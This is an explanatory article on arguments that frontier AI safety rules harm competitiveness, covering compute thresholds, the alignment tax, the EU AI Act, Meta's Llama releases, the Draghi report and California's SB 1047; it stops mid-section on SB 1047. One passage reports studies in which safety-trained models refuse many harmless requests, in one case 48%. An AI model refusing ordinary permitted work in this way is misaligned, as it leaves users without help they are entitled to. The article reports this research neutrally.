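# Competitiveness arguments against frontier AI regulation, 2024 to 2025

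## How a safety rule can cost competitiveness

A competitiveness argument against a regulation is the claim that the rule will make a firm, state or country lose ground to rivals that are not subject to it. In 2024 and 2025, companies, investors and governments made this argument against safety rules for the most advanced AI models in four main disputes. These concerned the duties that the European Union's AI Act places on developers of general-purpose models; SB 1047, a California bill on catastrophic risks from AI; the direction of the AI Action Summit in Paris; and an attempt in the US Congress to suspend the states' AI laws.

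### Frontier models and compute thresholds

Most of these rules concern frontier models, which are among the most capable AI models of their time, but definitions differ. *Data on AI Models*, a catalogue maintained by the research group Epoch AI, defines a frontier model as one that ranked in the top ten by training computation when it was released, so the threshold rises as models grow. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung et al., 2023) instead defines the term by dangerous capabilities that could cause severe harm. This ties a rule to the harm it is meant to prevent, but a regulator then has to judge what a model can do before knowing whether the rule covers it.

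Lawmakers have mostly dealt with the difficulty by using compute thresholds. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations a computer performs to train a model, and a compute threshold is the amount above which a rule applies. One Nvidia A100, a data-centre chip, performs about 1.9 × 10²⁰ operations in a week (Heim and Koessler, 2024, *Training Compute Thresholds*). At full speed, 10,000 of these chips would need about a year to reach 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. The EU set its threshold at 10²⁵, while SB 1047 combined 10²⁶ with a training cost above $100 million.

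Heim and Koessler defend training compute thresholds as a first filter for models that deserve a closer look. A developer can estimate a model's training compute before training starts, and an outsider such as a cloud provider can check it. A high threshold also spares firms that can't afford much compute. Epoch AI searched for publicly disclosed models trained with at least 10²⁵ operations and found 33.

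Compute thresholds are a crude way to decide which models a rule covers. Refinements after the main training run can improve a model as much as 5 to 20 times more compute would, and better algorithms let later developers reach the same ability with less compute. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) argues that nearly every major frontier rule in force or in draft relied on the belief that ever larger initial training runs drive progress, and that recent events had undermined this belief. If that is right, a threshold can cover one firm and miss a rival whose model is just as capable.

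### Where policy stood at the end of 2023

At the end of 2023 frontier developers in the United States had made promises and faced reporting duties, but no federal law set a safety standard for their models. In July seven companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) had given the White House voluntary commitments that included testing security before release, sharing information about risks and investing in cybersecurity, according to EPIC's *White House Announces New, Voluntary Commitments from Leading AI Companies* (2023). On 30 October Biden signed Executive Order 14110, printed in the Federal Register as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023). Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations had to report their training plans, how they protected the finished model against theft, and the results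 of red-team tests, which deliberately look for dangerous behaviour. The reporting provisions did not require a model to reach any particular score before release. That same week 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the EU met at Bletchley Park in England. In the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), they acknowledged a potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm" but also asked countries to consider a "pro-innovation and proportionate" approach to regulation. President Trump rescinded Biden's order on 20 January 2025.

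### Five claims

Opponents of frontier rules made five claims that are easy to run together. Each needs its own evidence.

The simplest way a safety rule can hurt competitiveness is by making compliance expensive. Anderljung and colleagues, who support regulation, concede that any cost on developers slows innovation, all else being equal. They also take seriously the claim that firms or talent will leave, and warn that regulation could be counterproductive if it gives companies a reason to move somewhere with lighter rules. One could test the cost claim by looking at budgets, and the relocation claim by looking at where companies put their headquarters, laboratories and staff, and whether the rule influenced those choices.

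A company can also withhold a product from the market that has the rule, without relocating. Customers there lose first, including local businesses that would have built on the product. Launch dates can show that a company withheld a product, but not why. It may have been waiting for translation, computing capacity, or an answer about another law.

The claim that foreign rivals will overtake is about countries more than firms, and usually about China. *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda*, a commentary on Vance's Paris speech from the R Street Institute, an American think tank, warns that autocratic governments will "fill the void" once regulation has ruined Western technology companies. This is the hardest of the claims to test, because a country's position also depends on its chips, energy, capital and researchers.

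Finally, opponents object to a "patchwork" of differing state laws that a company must follow at once. They argue that this burdens small firms most, since a startup needs much the same legal advice as a giant but has far less revenue to pay for it. The usual remedy is preemption, in which federal law overrides state law. As the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Preemption* (2019) explains, Congress can preempt state law expressly, or courts can infer its intent from a statute's structure and purpose.

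How much preemption would help depends on its form. Floor preemption overrides weaker state laws but leaves more protective ones in place. ChangeLab Solutions, a public-health law group, gives the example of the federal Clean Water Act, which lets states set stricter pollution standards than the federal one but not laxer ones. Ceiling preemption stops states from setting stricter rules than the federal one. A floor would therefore only partly help a company that wants a single national rule, because the strictest states could still differ from each other.

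The patchwork claim is also hard to reconcile with compute thresholds. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) wrote in June that SB 1047 would not create "exorbitant costs for startups", because the bill covered only models that cost over $100 million in computing power to train. Such a rule might still affect a small firm indirectly, if the developer of a model the firm uses raises prices or stops releasing the model openly, but the firm itself would not have to comply.

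### When a cost becomes a disadvantage

Even an expensive safety rule puts a firm at a competitive disadvantage only if four conditions all hold: the rule adds to what the firm would spend anyway, rivals avoid it, the added burden is large relative to the firm's revenue or time to market, and greater trust or fewer accidents don't offset that burden.

A safety rule's added cost is what it makes a firm spend beyond what the firm would have spent on safety anyway. The firm's whole safety budget overstates this cost, sometimes by a lot. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection judged that the risk assessments in SB 1047 broadly matched "procedures these developers already claim to implement". The assessments themselves would have added little cost if those claims were true. If the developers were exaggerating, the bill would have cost more, but the case for it would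 also have been stronger.

Whether the rule also covers a firm's rivals matters just as much. Jan Leike, who worked on alignment at OpenAI, wrote in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* that companies in a highly competitive market cannot afford large safety costs unless someone enforces universal standards. Opponents of a one-state law can therefore argue that competitors elsewhere will undercut the firms it covers, and supporters of a wider law can reply that it protects careful firms from careless ones.

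Leike thought that even a 10% cost disadvantage might be prohibitive, because customers who rent a model over the internet can easily switch suppliers. That judgement is about one kind of product, and a firm with loyal customers or a clearly better model could bear a larger disadvantage. The offsetting gains are harder to measure. A hospital may prefer a model with a documented test record, and a developer that catches a dangerous fault before release avoids lawsuits and a recall. But preventing an accident also protects the reputation of competitors who paid nothing to prevent it, which is one reason a firm may spend less on safety than would be best for the public.

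How a safety rule affects competitiveness depends largely on what triggers it. If a country requires safety tests for every model sold to its residents, foreign developers that sell there must run the tests too, and domestic developers cannot avoid them by moving their headquarters abroad. A developer can avoid the tests only by giving up its revenue from that country. Local firms can still be at a disadvantage if nearly all their customers are at home, because a multinational spreads the cost of the same tests over sales in many countries.

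Now suppose the country instead applies the tests to developers headquartered there, wherever they sell. Foreign rivals are exempt, even when they compete for the same customers, and a domestic firm can avoid the tests by moving its headquarters abroad. A threat to relocate therefore makes sense against this rule. It is weak against a rule on products sold in the country, because a company that moves must still comply if it wants to sell there. The more serious threat against a sales rule is to withhold the product from that market.

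### A worked example

All the figures in this example are invented. A firm spends $100 million on a training run, and a new law requires a safety programme that costs $3 million. The firm already spends $2 million on work that meets the law's terms, so the law adds $1 million, or 1% of the cost of the run. An opponent could still truthfully say that the programme costs 3% of the run.

A small developer with a $10 million run and no safety work so far would pay the full $3 million for the same programme, or 30% of the cost of the run. This is why people worry about small firms, and why some rules set thresholds that exempt them.

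Suppose next that the large firm's product will earn $50 million a month, and that the law delays its launch by one month. The firm could lose $50 million in sales, fifty times the extra $1 million it spends on safety work. Even a 15-hour delay could cost more than that extra work. A company can therefore be right that a law is costly even when the forms and tests are cheap.

The $50 million is an upper estimate. If a successor will replace the product on a fixed date, the firm permanently loses a month of sales by launching a month late. If the whole sales period moves back a month, the firm mainly loses the use of the money for that month, plus any customers who sign with a competitor in the meantime. Lost profit is also smaller than lost revenue, because the firm avoids the expense of serving the missing customers. The loss depends mostly on whether the law makes the firm wait, and a test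 that staff can run while training continues may cause no delay at all.

Uncertain liability is a third kind of cost. Suppose the law lets courts award damages when a model contributes to a disaster, and a bad judgment would cost the firm $500 million. If the law adds a one-in-a-thousand chance of such a judgment, the expected cost is $500,000, half the added cost of the programme. If the added chance is one in a hundred, the expected cost is $5 million. Nobody has enough case history to tell which figure is closer, so the firm may buy insurance, set money aside or drop a product it could lawfully have sold.

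The California Chamber of Commerce raised this kind of objection to an early version of SB 1047, in comments that the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quoted. It feared that developers would be liable for later uses of a model "over which they have no control". It also complained of a catch-22: to qualify for an exemption, a developer had to vouch for a model's safety before training it, but a model can be tested only after it is trained. The committee proposed deleting that exemption. Better drafting can remove such a contradiction, but some doubt about how courts will read "unreasonable risk" will remain until they decide cases.

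### The alignment tax

AI researchers called such losses the "alignment tax" before legislators took up the subject. The term covers the money, time or performance a developer loses by making an AI system safe instead of merely capable. It is broader than the added burden of a rule, because a developer may accept these losses without any law requiring it.

*A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell et al., 2021) used "alignment tax" to mean lost performance. It compared models with and without a prompt that steered them towards helpful, honest and harmless answers, and found only a small loss. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang et al., 2022) noted that developers might not adopt a technique with a high tax. Leike then split the tax into lost performance, development expense and time to deployment. He roughly guessed that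 developing InstructGPT, OpenAI's early instruction-following model, cost 5 to 20% as much as developing GPT-3, the model it started from. The process took about nine months at first, but the team could produce a good model within three once it could reuse its data and code.

The tax can also be negative. Leike reported that OpenAI's customers mostly preferred InstructGPT to untuned models of similar size, and in one comparison human raters preferred a 1.3-billion-parameter version to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026), a paper on building AI systems that follow the law, uses the term "alignment subsidy" for this possibility.

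### Do safety and competitiveness conflict?

The five claims rest on two opposed premises. One is that safety and competitiveness inherently conflict, because effort put into caution is taken away from capability and whoever is less cautious moves faster. The R Street Institute comes close to this view when it sets "permissionless innovation" against precaution. Vance said in Paris that "excessive regulation" could kill the industry, which leaves room for some regulation but gives little basis for agreeing on how much is excessive.

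The opposite view is that safety and competitiveness go together, or that a well-designed rule can make them do so. Biden's executive order on AI began from the premise that "realizing its myriad benefits requires mitigating its substantial risks". On this view, people will not rely on systems they distrust, and a serious accident could set back the whole industry.

Experiments on model training provide evidence for both sides. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) took a reasoning model, one trained to work through a problem at length before answering, and trained it further to refuse harmful requests. Training on blunt refusals cut the share of harmful answers from 60.4% to 0.8%, but it also cut average accuracy on three science and mathematics tests from 63.4% to 32.5%, below the 40.8% that the underlying model scored before it was trained to reason. Training on longer, reasoned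 refusals cut accuracy only to 56.3%, but 30.8% of answers were still harmful.

The trade-off between safety and reasoning is real, but it is specific to doing safety training after reasoning training. In *SAVeR²*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained for both at once. Whenever a training step towards safety would have worsened the model's reasoning, they removed the part of the step that did the damage. On a model with 7 billion parameters, the average safety score rose from 44.0 to 92.8, while general ability fell only from 65.5 to 64.8. However, the trained model refused 48% of harmless requests on tests of needless refusal, compared with 5% for the original. A version trained with harmless requests in the mix still refused 22%, which a paying customer would notice.

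The loss in performance from making a model safer varies greatly by method in laboratory studies, and better methods have reduced it. These results are less informative about the cost of a law that requires tests, reports and incident notices, since a developer can do all of those without changing the model.

Lawmakers can make a safety rule less burdensome by setting a threshold that exempts small developers, accepting tests that a firm already runs, and giving the regulator a short deadline so that reviews do not delay launches. Heim and Koessler add that precautions triggered by compute alone should be removable if they prove unnecessary. These choices do less to address competition from developers in other jurisdictions. A state can bind everyone who sells within its borders, but it cannot make a Chinese developer run the same tests before selling in Brazil or Indonesia. That would require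 an agreement between governments.

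## The EU's rules for general-purpose AI models, 2023 to 2024

The EU's AI Act began as a law about how people use AI. The European Commission's first draft, published in April 2021, placed the heaviest duties on "high-risk" uses such as screening job applicants. It had no rules specifically for models that customers could adapt to almost any purpose. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, many businesses began to build products on a handful of such models. A flaw in one model could then appear in every product built on it, and the businesses had few ways to find it.

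On 14 June 2023 the European Parliament adopted a negotiating position that would put duties on developers of "foundation models", its term for what the final AI Act calls general-purpose AI (GPAI) models. Members approved it by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2023, *Do Foundation Model Providers Comply with the Draft EU AI Act?*). The duties would apply to every developer of such a model, whatever its size.

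Bommasani and colleagues at Stanford University scored ten leading models against twelve of the duties in Parliament's draft. According to Axios' *Today's AI models flunk EU's draft rules, study finds* (2023), the open model BLOOM scored highest, with 36 points out of 48. Anthropic's model got 7, and the German company Aleph Alpha's got 5, the lowest score. The researchers used public information, so a low score indicated secrecy more than danger. Still, Aleph Alpha would have had to change more than any other developer on the list if the draft had become law.

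### The companies' open letter

Two weeks after the vote, more than 150 executives, including the heads of Renault and Siemens, asked the EU to reconsider the rules (Shin, 2023, *Over 150 top execs fear Europe will create a 'critical productivity gap'*). In their *Open letter to the representatives of the European Commission*, they predicted "disproportionate compliance costs" and liability risks for anyone developing or using foundation models. They wrote that innovative companies would move abroad, investors would withdraw their capital, and Europe would fall behind the United States in productivity.

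The signatories gave no figures for any of this. The Act's scope also weakens their relocation claim, because it covers anyone who places a model on the EU market, wherever the company has its headquarters. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) explains that a developer who builds a model into its own product and sells only that product has normally still placed the model on the market. The worry about investors is harder to dismiss, since a young European company may have few sales over which to spread the cost of compliance.

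The signatories supported some regulation, writing that lawmakers should enforce a duty of care, labels on AI-generated content and safety testing before release. They disliked the idea of a detailed statute and proposed broad principles that an expert EU body would apply and update.

Three founders of Mistral AI, a Paris start-up then about two months old, signed the letter. So did Cédric O, a former French minister for digital affairs who became Mistral's main lobbyist. The campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory (2024) names him as one of the letter's three initiators. It also reports that in 2022, as a minister, he said "we need more regulation", even if that meant differing from the United States.

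### The proposal for self-regulation

In October 2023 Spain, which was chairing the EU governments' side of the negotiations, proposed a tiered compromise. All foundation models would have transparency duties, and "very capable" ones, identified by a compute threshold, would have further duties. A third tier would cover systems with very many users.

The European AI Forum's *Regulation of Foundation Models / General Purpose AI in the EU AI Act* (2023), a statement that Aleph Alpha joined, rejected the compute threshold. It denied any correlation between the number of operations used in training and a model's capabilities, beyond its size. This is overstated. Compute is a crude measure of capability, but it does improve models, which is why developers spend heavily on it.

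The Forum's own proposal would have required every developer to document its model, training data and risks, and to test the model internally for dangerous behaviour. Developers who published their models would have no further duties. Those who kept them closed would also need outside testing before release and independent audits afterwards, regardless of how much compute their models used. Yet Aleph Alpha insisted in its lobbying papers, which the German group LobbyControl obtained, that lawmakers should regulate only applications and not models, according to Corporate Europe Observatory.

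The French and German governments took up that simpler position. At a technical meeting around 10 November, they asked negotiators to drop all the planned rules for foundation models, and Parliament's representatives ended the meeting two hours early, Tech Policy Press reported. Kai Zenner, an adviser to one of Parliament's members, told the privacy professionals' association IAPP that he left the room thinking the Act had at most a 10% chance of passing.

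Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, gave the argument its best-known form in a statement that Willison (2023) reproduced. He compared a foundation model to an engine, and then to the programming language C, noting that governments ban malware written in C but not the language itself. The comparison has two flaws. Governments do regulate engines, including their exhaust. And a model has abilities that its developer gave it through training and can test for, whereas C does nothing until somebody writes a program. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on risks from AI, added in *Protect the EU AI Act* that a model is already a product, because companies such as OpenAI charge customers for access to their models.

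A week or so later, France, Germany and Italy set out their alternative in *An innovation-friendly approach based on European values for the AI Act* (2023), a non-paper, which is an informal document that governments use in negotiations. They proposed "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct". Each developer would publish a model card, a short description of a model's capabilities, limits, known biases and security test results. A new body could check the cards. Governments would consider penalties only if developers repeatedly broke the codes and failed to correct the breaches. The three governments also opposed having two tiers of foundation models.

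Germany, France and Italy presented their position as industrial policy as much as a legal principle. They wrote that the EU needed rules under which "European players can emerge". Volker Wissing, the German digital minister, told Reuters that Europe had to regulate applications rather than technology to play in the "top AI league worldwide" (*Germany, France and Italy reach agreement on future AI regulation*, 2023). Meyer, in *Europe's quest to lead in AI regulation is in serious doubt* (2023), pointed to narrower motives, writing that Germany was championing Aleph Alpha, which had money from SAP and Bosch, and that Mistral had Cédric O, an ally of President Macron, to lobby for it.

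Axel Voss, a German member of Parliament's negotiating team, replied that even minimum standards for self-regulation would have to cover transparency, cybersecurity and information for other businesses, which Parliament was already asking for. If so, the disagreement was over who would check compliance and whether anyone could impose fines.

European businesses disagreed over binding rules. Meyer noted that the creative industries wanted them, largely so that developers would have to disclose their training data. The technology industry's associations sided with the three governments. In DIGITALEUROPE's *Let's give AI in Europe a fighting chance* (2023), they urged negotiators not to regulate new European developers "out of existence" and warned that a company with 50 employees could spend well over €300,000 to put one AI product on the market. That figure derives from estimates for the Act's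 high-risk uses, so it is a poor guide to what Mistral would have spent on documenting a model.

### How much the lobbying mattered

Mistral and Aleph Alpha had unusual access to senior officials for companies of their size. Corporate Europe Observatory counted 12 meetings between Aleph Alpha and German ministers or state secretaries from June to November 2023, including one with Chancellor Scholz. Mistral had 22 employees, and its representatives met the Commission's top digital official about two months after the company was founded. Stanislas Polu, the head of another French start-up, Dust, wrote after a dinner with President Macron that he had said something one week and heard the president announce a policy based on it the next.

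The timing and the shared wording make it likely that lobbying influenced the governments, but these contacts do not prove that it changed their minds. The German economy ministry had its own reasons to promote a domestic AI industry, and Wissing's preference for regulating applications matched the Commission's original design. Both companies welcomed the final Act. Mensch called it "perfectly manageable for us", and Aleph Alpha's founder, Jonas Andrulis, called it fine after "significant improvements on the finish line".

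### What the December agreement kept

Negotiators reached a deal in December 2023 after about 36 hours of talks. They accepted Spain's two-tier structure, which France, Germany and Italy had opposed, and made the duties binding and enforceable by fines. In exchange, Parliament dropped most of the requirements it had wanted for ordinary developers.

Article 53 of the Act applies to every provider of a GPAI model, meaning the company that develops it, or has it developed, and puts it on the market. The European Commission's *Article 53* page gives four main duties:

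- keep up-to-date technical documentation, including how the provider trained and tested the model and the results of its evaluations, and hand it to the authorities on request;
- give businesses that build the model into their own systems enough information to understand its capabilities and limits and to meet their own duties under the Act;
- have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, which includes identifying and respecting the wishes of rights holders who have opted out of text and data mining;
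- publish a "sufficiently detailed" summary of the content used for training, on a template from the AI Office, the Commission's unit for enforcing these rules.

*Article 55* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) sets further duties for providers of GPAI models with systemic risk, the Act's category for the most capable models. They must evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing (red-teaming), and assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level. They must also report serious incidents and possible remedies to the AI Office without undue delay, and protect the model and its physical infrastructure with adequate cybersecurity.

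Parliament had wanted to apply many of these requirements to all developers. The law firm Fieldfisher described Parliament's proposed documentation duties as extremely extensive. Parliament had also wanted developers to build in safeguards against output that breaks EU law.

| Subject | Parliament, June 2023: all foundation models | Final Act |
|---|---|---|
| Risks | Identify and reduce foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment and democracy | Assess and mitigate systemic risks, for models with systemic risk only |
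| Testing | Test throughout development, with independent experts | Evaluation duty for models with systemic risk only; others document the tests they ran |
| Training data | Check sources for suitability and bias | No general duty to vet data; all providers document it |
| Copyright | Summary of protected training material, for generative models | Copyright policy and public training summary, for all |
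| Energy | Reduce energy use and waste | Document energy use |
| Public register | Register every model in an EU database | Notify the Commission of models with systemic risk |

The final Act's rules for ordinary developers are therefore closer to the three governments' model cards, though they carry penalties, while its rules for developers of very large models are closer to what Parliament had asked for.

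### Threshold, open models, fines and dates

A model counts as having systemic risk if it has "high-impact capabilities", and the Act presumes it has them once its training has used more than 10²⁵ operations in total. The Commission can also designate a model below that threshold, and can change the threshold as technology develops, according to the European Commission's *Article 51* page. A provider must notify the AI Office within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that it will, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 112*. The provider may then argue that its model, exceptionally, does not pose systemic risks.

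Open-source developers get a partial exemption. If they release a model under a free licence that lets others use, change and share it, and publish its weights (the numbers that training produces) along with information on its architecture and use, they can skip the first two duties in Article 53. They still need a copyright policy and a public training summary. The exemption doesn't cover models with systemic risk. These terms matter for the argument about European champions because Mistral had made its name by publishing its models' weights.

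The maximum fine is 3% of a provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to the European Commission's *Article 101* page. The €15 million limit therefore applies to companies with a turnover below €500 million, and for a start-up with sales of €30 million it would be half a year's revenue. The Commission has to keep fines proportionate, so a start-up is unlikely to pay the maximum for missing paperwork. But its investors may still ask about the possibility, so the executives' complaint about liability has some substance.

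The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its duties for general-purpose AI models have applied since 2 August 2025. The Act gave providers until 2 August 2027 to comply for models already on the market by then. The Commission could not impose fines in the first year, and its enforcement began on 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. Providers can use a voluntary code of practice to show that they comply. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments adopted in 2026, left the duties in Article 53 unchanged.

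### Few firms above the threshold, many below it

Supporters of the rules replied to the companies that the expensive duties would apply to almost no developers in Europe. When negotiators settled on the threshold of 10²⁵ operations, only GPT-4 and perhaps Google's Gemini and one or two other models exceeded it, according to *What's Missing from the EU AI Act*, a Verfassungsblog article by the law professor Philipp Hacker. He expected compliance for somewhat smaller models to cost roughly 1% of total development costs, which he thought Mistral and Aleph Alpha could and should pay. He called the minimum duties for other models "a tiger too toothless". Hacker had signed the executives' open letter criticizing Parliament's draft six months earlier, but he still found the final version too weak.

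He estimated the 1% before any company had complied, and the share would be higher for a cheaper model. The number of covered models also grew quickly. The threshold did not cover Europe's start-ups in December 2023, but because it was fixed, successful ones were bound to cross it before long. By Epoch AI's estimates, Mistral did so in 2024 with Mistral Large 2, one of the 33 models in Epoch's later count.

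Competitiveness can also be an argument for regulating foundation models, because far more European companies build on them than develop them. If the model's developer has no duties, a small company that uses the model in, say, recruitment software must answer for faults it cannot examine. Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM, 2023) called it myopic to put every burden on these businesses, since developers often have the bargaining power to dictate contracts. It proposed disclosure duties for all developers, which it expected to add very little cost, and further duties for a high-impact tier. *A law for foundation models*, published on the OECD's AI policy site, also presents regulation of these models as a way to make competition fairer.

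The final Act entitles those businesses to the information in Article 53, and they can complain to the European Commission if a provider fails to supply it. Providers may withhold trade secrets, so how much the businesses gain depends on how informative the documents turn out to be. The principle of placing these duties on the developer is still sound, because moving them to its customers doesn't remove the cost of finding a model's faults and leaves many companies to repeat work that one could do better.

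### Mistral's deal with Microsoft

In February 2024, before Parliament's final vote on the Act, Mistral announced a partnership in which Microsoft would invest €15 million and offer Mistral's models through its cloud service. The timing embarrassed the governments that had defended Mistral as a European alternative to American technology. MLex's *Mistral AI, Microsoft talks overlapped with lobbying EU AI Act* reported that Mistral had been negotiating with Microsoft while it lobbied for looser rules. Green members of Parliament asked the Commission to examine whether Mistral had served as a front for Microsoft, and the Commission said it would look at the deal under competition law.

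Nobody produced evidence that Microsoft had directed Mistral's lobbying. Mistral had its own reasons to want lighter duties, and Microsoft's €15 million investment was too little to buy control, at less than 1% of the company's €2 billion valuation (Jacobin, 2024). But the deal did weaken the claim that lighter rules would secure Europe's technological independence. Mistral needed computing power and a route to customers, and it got both from an American company even though the negotiators had given it rules it could accept.

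In September 2024, eleven months before the AI Act's GPAI duties applied, Aleph Alpha stopped competing to build large general-purpose language models and turned to helping companies and governments use AI. Its chief executive, Jonas Andrulis, told Bloomberg that having a European language model was not enough of a business. The AI Act may have made investors more cautious, but the cost of keeping up with OpenAI and Google was by far the larger problem.

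### Why Meta withheld its multimodal models

In July 2024 Meta told Axios that it would release a multimodal version of Llama, its family of open models, in the coming months, but not in the EU. A multimodal model works with images or sound as well as text. Meta blamed "the unpredictable nature of the European regulatory environment", and many commentators saw the decision as an early drawback of the AI Act.

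Meta's complaint was about data protection. It had planned to train its models on public posts by European users of Facebook and Instagram, and had sent users more than two billion notices about the plan. In June the Irish Data Protection Commission, which supervises Meta under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), asked it to stop, and Meta paused the training. Axios reported that Meta's problem was with the GDPR, not the AI Act. In an open letter in September, Meta and a group of European companies, including Spotify and SAP, again blamed data-protection authorities for uncertainty over which data developers could use.

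Meta's releases support this explanation. On 23 July 2024 it made the text-only Llama 3.1 available in the EU, including a 405-billion-parameter version trained with 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, well above the Act's threshold. The multimodal Llama 3.2 models that it withheld in September were much smaller. If the AI Act had been the reason, Meta would have been more likely to withhold the large text model.

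Even the GDPR only partly explains Meta's decision to withhold the models from the EU. Britain had kept almost the same data-protection law after leaving the EU, yet Meta planned to release the models there because it expected clearer answers from the British regulator. So the company was objecting to how authorities applied the law, and perhaps also pressing them to decide in its favour.

Whatever the motive, the terms for Llama 3.2 put European developers at a disadvantage. Meta did not license the multimodal models to companies based in the EU, but it allowed Europeans to use products that contained them. A company in Texas could therefore build such a product and sell it in Lyon, where local competitors were not allowed to build one.

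### The Draghi report

Mario Draghi, a former president of the European Central Bank, brought these complaints together in *The future of European competitiveness*, a report written at the Commission's request and published on 9 September 2024. He argued that Europe had fallen behind the United States in productivity mainly because it had so few large technology companies, and that it was about to miss the chance to catch up that AI offered. About 70% of foundation models since 2017 had come from the United States. He estimated that the EU needed an extra €750 to €800 billion of investment a year across the whole economy, or 4.4 to 4.7% of its GDP.

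Draghi criticizes the AI Act as an example of a precautionary law that imposes requirements before any harm has occurred, and notes that some leading models already exceed its compute threshold. He also finds overlaps and possible inconsistencies between the Act and the GDPR, which could leave European companies unsure whether they may develop or use a new system. He doesn't estimate the cost of the GPAI duties, which would have been difficult because they would not apply for almost another year. He calls the aims of both laws commendable, but thinks Europe faces a trade-off between strong upfront safeguards and lighter rules that would encourage investment.

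His criticism of data protection is broader. He writes that national authorities interpret and enforce the GDPR differently, and that limits on storing and processing data make it expensive to assemble the large datasets developers need for training. He proposes simpler rules, uniform enforcement and an end to the overlaps with the AI Act. Meta made similar complaints that summer.

The gap in capital is far larger than any estimate of compliance costs. The EU raised 5% of the world's venture capital, compared with 52% for the United States and 40% for China, and its companies received 6% of global funding for AI start-ups, compared with 61% for American ones. Draghi names Mistral and Aleph Alpha as companies that needed large investments to compete and could not find them in European markets. He also reports that nearly 30% of the European start-ups that reached a value of $1 billion between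 2008 and 2021 moved their headquarters abroad, mostly to the United States. That period ended before Parliament had proposed any duties for foundation models, although advocates of lighter AI rules often cite the figure.

European start-ups also face a fragmented market, since those that expand beyond their home country meet different national requirements and authorities. Draghi counts around 100 EU laws focused on technology and more than 270 regulators active in digital networks across the member states. The AI Act adds to the number of laws, but it avoids fragmented enforcement for GPAI models by making the Commission solely responsible for it.

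In *Situating the Current Political Moment*, the AI Now Institute, an American research group critical of the industry, objects that Draghi and others largely assert that AI will sustain Europe's social model and its green transition, without showing how. But Draghi's ranking of the obstacles has unexpected support. *EU's AI regulation is far from ideal but is 'workable'* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reports that in March 2025 Mensch called the AI Act "workable" and said it was not Europe's biggest problem. He was more concerned about the fragmented market and European companies' lack of ambition in adopting AI. Draghi himself, however, called for a pause in part of the Act in September 2025.

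## California's SB 1047, February to September 2024

Most of the developers that a frontier rule would cover were employers in California, so the competitiveness argument there was largely about where companies and engineers would go. Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 on 7 February 2024, five months after publishing an outline and asking for comments. Three advocacy groups sponsored it: the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action. The state Senate passed it 32 to 1 on 21 May, according to FastDemocracy's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024).

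Investors, developers and members of Congress ran their main campaign against the bill over the next three months. Lawmakers amended it ten times in total, so an objection that was correct for one version could be wrong about the next.

### What the final bill required

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) applied to "covered models". Until 2027 this meant models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and more than $100 million of computing power. A company could also create a new covered model by fine-tuning an existing one (training it further on new data) if it used at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations and spent more than $10 million. From 2027 a state agency would set the thresholds for operations, but only the Legislature could change the dollar amounts, apart from adjustments for inflation.

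The developer's main duty was to take reasonable care that its model did not pose an unreasonable risk of causing or materially enabling a "critical harm". The bill's definition covered mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. It also covered mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, or from a model acting with little human oversight in ways that would be crimes if a person did them. The definition included other harms of similar gravity but excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere.

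Before it began training, a developer had to:

- protect the model against theft and misuse, including by sophisticated attackers;
- be able to shut down promptly the training run and every copy of the model under its control;
- adopt a written safety and security protocol that described its tests for critical harm and the conditions for a shutdown, and publish a redacted copy.

The bill required the developer to test the model before release, keep records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests, and put appropriate safeguards in place. The developer could not release a model that still posed an unreasonable risk, but it did not need a licence or the state's approval. Each year it had to send the Attorney General a statement of compliance signed by a senior officer, and from 2026 it also had to hire an independent auditor. It had to report a safety incident within 72 hours. Operators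 of large computing clusters had to check the identity of customers who rented enough computing power to train a covered model.

If a violation caused death, injury or property damage, or created an imminent threat to public safety, the Attorney General could seek a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the model's training compute, and up to 30% for later violations. If that compute cost $100 million, the maximum penalties would be $10 million and $30 million. Developers' larger exposure was to damages, including punitive damages, which the bill did not cap. The bill also protected employees and contractors who told the authorities about violations or unreasonable risks.

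The technology trade association NetChoice warned in its *SB 1047 Joint Veto Letter to Newsom* (2024) that California was following Europe, and that some of the bill's mandates went further than the EU AI Act. Some did go further than the Act's duties for general-purpose models, which do not include the annual outside audits or shutdown capability that SB 1047 required. But California's compute threshold was ten times the Act's. In June 2024 the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection estimated that the most advanced models used about a tenth of that amount. Llama 3.1, which Meta released the following month, used more than a third.

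### Would companies and engineers leave?

In June, about 140 AI start-ups or their founders signed a letter organised by Y Combinator, a San Francisco firm that funds and trains start-ups. They wrote that the bill could "gravely harm California's ability to retain its AI talent", as quoted in Geek News Central's *Little Tech Brings a Big Flex to Sacramento* (2024). Google said the bill would make California one of the world's least favourable places to develop AI, and Meta said it would deter innovation in the state, according to The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (2024).

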